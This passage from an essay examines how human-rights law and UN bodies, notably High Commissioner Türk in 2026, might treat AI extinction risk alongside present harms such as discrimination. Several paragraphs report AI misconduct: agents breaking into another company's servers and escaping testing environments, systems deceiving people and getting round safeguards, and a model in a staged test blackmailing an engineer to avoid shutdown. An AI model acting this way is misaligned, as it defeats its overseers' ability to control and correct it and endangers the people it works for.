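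Climate campaigners did better in the 2019 *Urgenda* case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life, and held that a risk can be "immediate" without being close in time if it directly threatens the people concerned. The Human Rights Committee was more cautious that year in the case of Ioane Teitiota, whom New Zealand had deported to Kiribati. It accepted that rising seas might make the islands uninhabitable, but thought that 10 to 15 years left time for protective measures.

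A government could also reply that there is still time to deal with AI. The Dutch judges could rely on decades of climate science and on targets that governments had already accepted, and the UN's Scientific Panel may eventually supply something similar for AI. A judge could cite the Panel's finding that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, but would still have no probability of extinction to work with.

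The probability does not have to be high. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year, the average person's risk of dying that way would be slightly lower than their risk of dying on the roads, which kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one in 7,000. General Comment 36 names traffic accidents among the dangers that states should address. An official who accepted the estimate could therefore defend AI safety rules on the same grounds as speed limits, without any theory about future generations. At one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths a year, and the same reasoning would justify very little.

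Real estimates vary at least that much. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* quotes an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. That is about 1% a year, roughly 70 times the road risk. Some researchers consider the danger negligible. A court is unlikely to choose between these estimates based on anyone's personal guess.

Even a state that accepts a high estimate of the risk has a limited duty, because the Committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens. Requiring companies to test their models and report accidents would easily qualify. A ban on training more capable models is harder to justify this way, because a government could argue that those models might save patients, who also have a right to life.

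### Victims, borders and future people

A person who brings a human-rights case must also usually show that they are a victim. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint against Switzerland from four older women and the KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older women. The four women failed because they could not show that climate change affected them severely enough as individuals. The association won under the right to private and family life, and the Court did not rule on the right to life. A risk of extinction threatens everyone, so individuals would struggle to show that it affects them in particular. An association might have a better chance, but the Court made that exception specifically for climate change and might not extend it to AI.

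On the same day, the Court rejected claims by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee goes further in General Comment 36, which expects states to make sure that companies on their territory do not cause foreseeable deaths abroad. The American government would therefore owe people in Kenya some protection from a Californian company's AI model.

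But most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, where this argument has the least legal force. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but denies that it applies outside American territory, and neither country lets individuals complain to the Committee. A European court could order its own government to do more but could not stop a training run in Texas.

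Judges usually treat future people as a reason for states to act, not as people with claims of their own. In 1982 the Human Rights Committee considered a complaint about radioactive waste in a Canadian town, which a resident had brought on behalf of present and future generations. The Committee treated the reference to future generations as an expression of concern. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law in 2021 because it left too much of the burden until after 2030, but the complainants whose freedom the Court protected were already alive. Longtermists will find this unsatisfactory, but it doesn't defeat the argument that human-rights language can cover extinction risk, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill many people who are alive now.

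### Why many rights organisations object

Rights organisations can accept all this law and still think it unwise to campaign on extinction. After the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) called it a "brutal double irony" that the people giving the warning were building the technology and had the power to make it safer. Amnesty pointed them to human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for the harm it may do and acts to prevent it. This is a fair complaint about the signatories' conduct, but they could be hypocrites and still be right about the risk.

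Many advocates worry that a focus on extinction risk draws attention away from people AI already harms. AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* acknowledges that frontier models may have prompted Britain's 2023 summit, but points to existing systems that affect workers' pay, social benefits and migrants. In Just Security's *Beyond AI safety narratives*, advocates who have worked for bans on facial recognition want to free some areas of policy from "overblown AI discourse" altogether.

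Public opinion research gives less reason than one might expect to worry that existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. Parliaments and regulators face a harder trade-off, because an inspector testing a model for cyberattack skills cannot check a benefits system at the same time.

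Critics also consider the evidence speculative, and in 2023 most of it was. CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* recounts how OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's servers, and how Anthropic, Meta and others have reported similar incidents. Developers can clearly lose control of a system temporarily, but nobody has shown that a more capable system could prevent them from ever regaining control, or that it would then kill people.

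*UN Global Digital Compact*, by the digital-rights group Access Now, makes a more specific objection about money. It describes the growing influence of organisations aligned with the "billionaire-backed" effective altruism community as a threat to rights-based governance, and remarks on how many have "future" in their names. The concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and FLI, also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and an investor like him might gain from safety rules that only big companies can afford. But he would probably lose money from the pause or ban that FLI has called for, so FLI's funding does not explain its policies well. Disclosure of donors would help readers judge other possible conflicts.

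The most serious conflict is over power. Global Issues' *AI Governance* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that any framework will fall short if it does not address the concentration of AI in a few companies. Licences for large models, closed weights and confidential safety tests could increase that concentration or give more power to security agencies.

Part of the conflict goes away if a company keeps the model secret but discloses evidence of what it does. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises a report by Türk's office that recommends curbing trade-secret claims that impede access to justice. The report also recommends independent risk assessments that involve the people affected. A company could keep a dangerous model's weights on a guarded server and still give a court the model's test results. That would not help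 people whose government uses its inspection powers to obtain better surveillance tools.

### Whether the same tools serve both aims

Those who want to reconcile concerns about discrimination and extinction usually argue that audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection help against both. The Simon Institute made a similar argument to the UN, saying that the two kinds of harm have common causes. Whether this approach works in practice depends on how legislators define the terms.

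California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. An engineer who found that a model was unfairly rejecting black applicants for loans would usually need protection from another law. If legislators instead protected only reports of illegal conduct, that engineer would be covered, but a colleague who found that a model hid its abilities from testers might have nothing illegal to report.

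Rights groups mainly want incident reports about people who have suffered harm, while those who worry about loss of control also want reports of near misses inside laboratories. One reporting system could collect both, but the two groups might disagree about what to publish. Someone who has wrongly lost a benefit needs the facts made public, whereas publishing a way around a model's pathogen safeguards could help the next attacker.

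The peace offer still has value, because either camp on its own would struggle to win a regulator with inspection powers. But the two camps should agree on the definitions before they campaign, or the minister who drafts the bill will choose them.

### What the High Commissioner said in 2026

Türk's position changed during 2026. In February, when he attended the AI summit in India, he regarded inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human-rights risk from AI's rapid expansion, according to Sharma's *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (2026). On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that he agreed with people inside the industry who feared an "existential risk to humanity" from advanced AI. He also called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety before it is too late, according to the UN Office at Geneva's transcript, *HRC63* (UNOG, 2026).

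His letter a week later was much more detailed. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that he called AI's harms "not hypothetical", citing discrimination and surveillance, and then warned that recent AI systems had deceived people and got round safeguards. He concluded that all human rights were at risk, including the right to life. He did not separate the legal argument about catastrophe from the one about present harms, and asked for measures against both.

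| What Türk asked for | From whom | Who had raised it before |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed red lines | Countries that host AI or belong to its supply chain | Rights groups and The Future Society |
| Independent verification, with access to models, documents and testing environments | States that host the leading companies | LawZero, with similar requests from rights groups |
| Mandatory reports of serious incidents in testing and use, and a body that can investigate at once | The same states | The Simon Institute, on incident reports |
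| Continuing human rights due diligence | Companies and states | Amnesty International, among many others |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe | Companies | Several leaders at the UN's July Dialogue had warned about it |
| No legal personality for AI systems | States | UNESCO, in its Recommendation |

The limit on recursive self-improvement is the most distinctive of these requests. It is also fully precautionary, since companies would have to hold back before anyone had proved harm. Türk described industry self-regulation as an urgent first step but "nowhere near sufficient".

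Events explain the change better than submissions do. In his speech, Türk credited insiders and mentioned AI that escapes its testing environment, which CNA took as a reference to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. He also mentioned AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, probably referring to a test Anthropic published in 2025, in which a model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair. Because the situation was staged, the test is weaker evidence than the break-in, but it was famous.

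Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026) connects the letter with the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon resigned the day after Türk's speech, and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace four days after that. Both events could have affected the letter, but they happened too late to explain the speech.

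No existential-risk organisation is known to have made a submission to Türk's office. One may still have briefed his staff, and The Future Society's campaign may have made "red lines" a more natural phrase for them to use. The Standard's *Scientists urge global AI red lines as leaders gather at UN* shows that the campaign had put engineered pandemics and systematic human-rights violations in the same sentence a year before his speech. But rights groups had used "red lines" for years, so his use of the phrase does not show who influenced him.

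### What gets lost in translation

People who worry mainly about extinction have the opposite fear to Amnesty's. If they describe the danger in terms of rights and development, officials may adopt the measures but forget how bad the outcome could be, how soon it might come, and why anyone must act before the harm occurs.

The severity of the risk seems the easiest part to lose. Within a week, Türk went from an existential risk "to humanity" to existential risks "to every aspect of our lives", a phrase that could cover unemployment. Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports that his office's examples of the risks included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems. UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, an edited summary of the speech, keeps the demand for cast-iron guarantees but omits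 the sentence on existential risk. The editors had to cut a half-hour speech to about seven minutes and probably meant nothing by the omission, but a diplomat who read only the summary would have missed the main reason for the guarantees.

Linking AI safety to development goals makes it seem less urgent, because those goals run for many years and governments are used to missing them. According to Türk, only 36% of the targets in the UN's 2030 agenda were making progress. An official who considers AI safety part of that agenda may treat it as one more long-term aim.

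Human-rights language is better at conveying the need to act before harm occurs. Compensation would be useless after an extinction, but human-rights law also contains duties to prevent deaths. Raja (2026) reports in *UN*, written for the Third World Network, that Türk praised in the same speech an early-warning system that let Switzerland evacuate the village of Blatten before it was buried. He evidently had no difficulty treating prevention as part of human rights.

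### Translation or open naming

CSER, FLI and the Simon Institute mostly expressed their concerns in language officials already used. This got them heard without an argument about extinction, but it also let drafters apply their proposals to smaller problems. The researchers around the Global Priorities Institute named extinction openly, and the UN's advisory body responded by treating it as one extreme in a debate. But the researchers put their reasons on record, so readers can see what the body declined to adopt.

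Drafters can take a middle course by naming loss of control without stating its worst consequences. The EU's rules on systemic risk, the UN Panel's report and the British committee's proposed ban all do roughly this. Engineers can test whether a model resists shutdown, and two governments can agree on that test even if they disagree completely about extinction. But "loss of control" does not cover someone deliberately using a system under their control to make a pathogen, so drafters need separate wording for misuse.

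Other campaigners put both sets of concerns in one document. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published a declaration in March 2026 that warns of potentially catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks from AI and also condemns mass surveillance and discrimination. Combining the concerns makes it harder to accuse the signatories of ignoring present harms, but a drafter can easily keep only the concerns that governments already support.

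For someone writing a submission now, a specific request about control that plainly states the possible consequences looks like the best choice, but the evidence for this is thin. In five of the clearest cases, CSER at the Council of Europe and FLI and the Simon Institute on the Global Digital Compact translated extinction risk into other terms, while the researchers at the UN's advisory body and Roman Yampolskiy before the British committee stated it openly. Only Yampolskiy's request has a close and distinctive match in the resulting text. A single success placed at random among the five would fall on an open case two times in five.

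Yampolskiy also spoke for himself, not for an existential-risk organisation, and the committee may have got its ban from someone else. Its chair was already worried about extinction, and it finished its report after a summer of AI security incidents. FLI and the Simon Institute wrote in early 2023 for a text that every government had to accept. They might have fared no better even if they had used the word "extinction" throughout.
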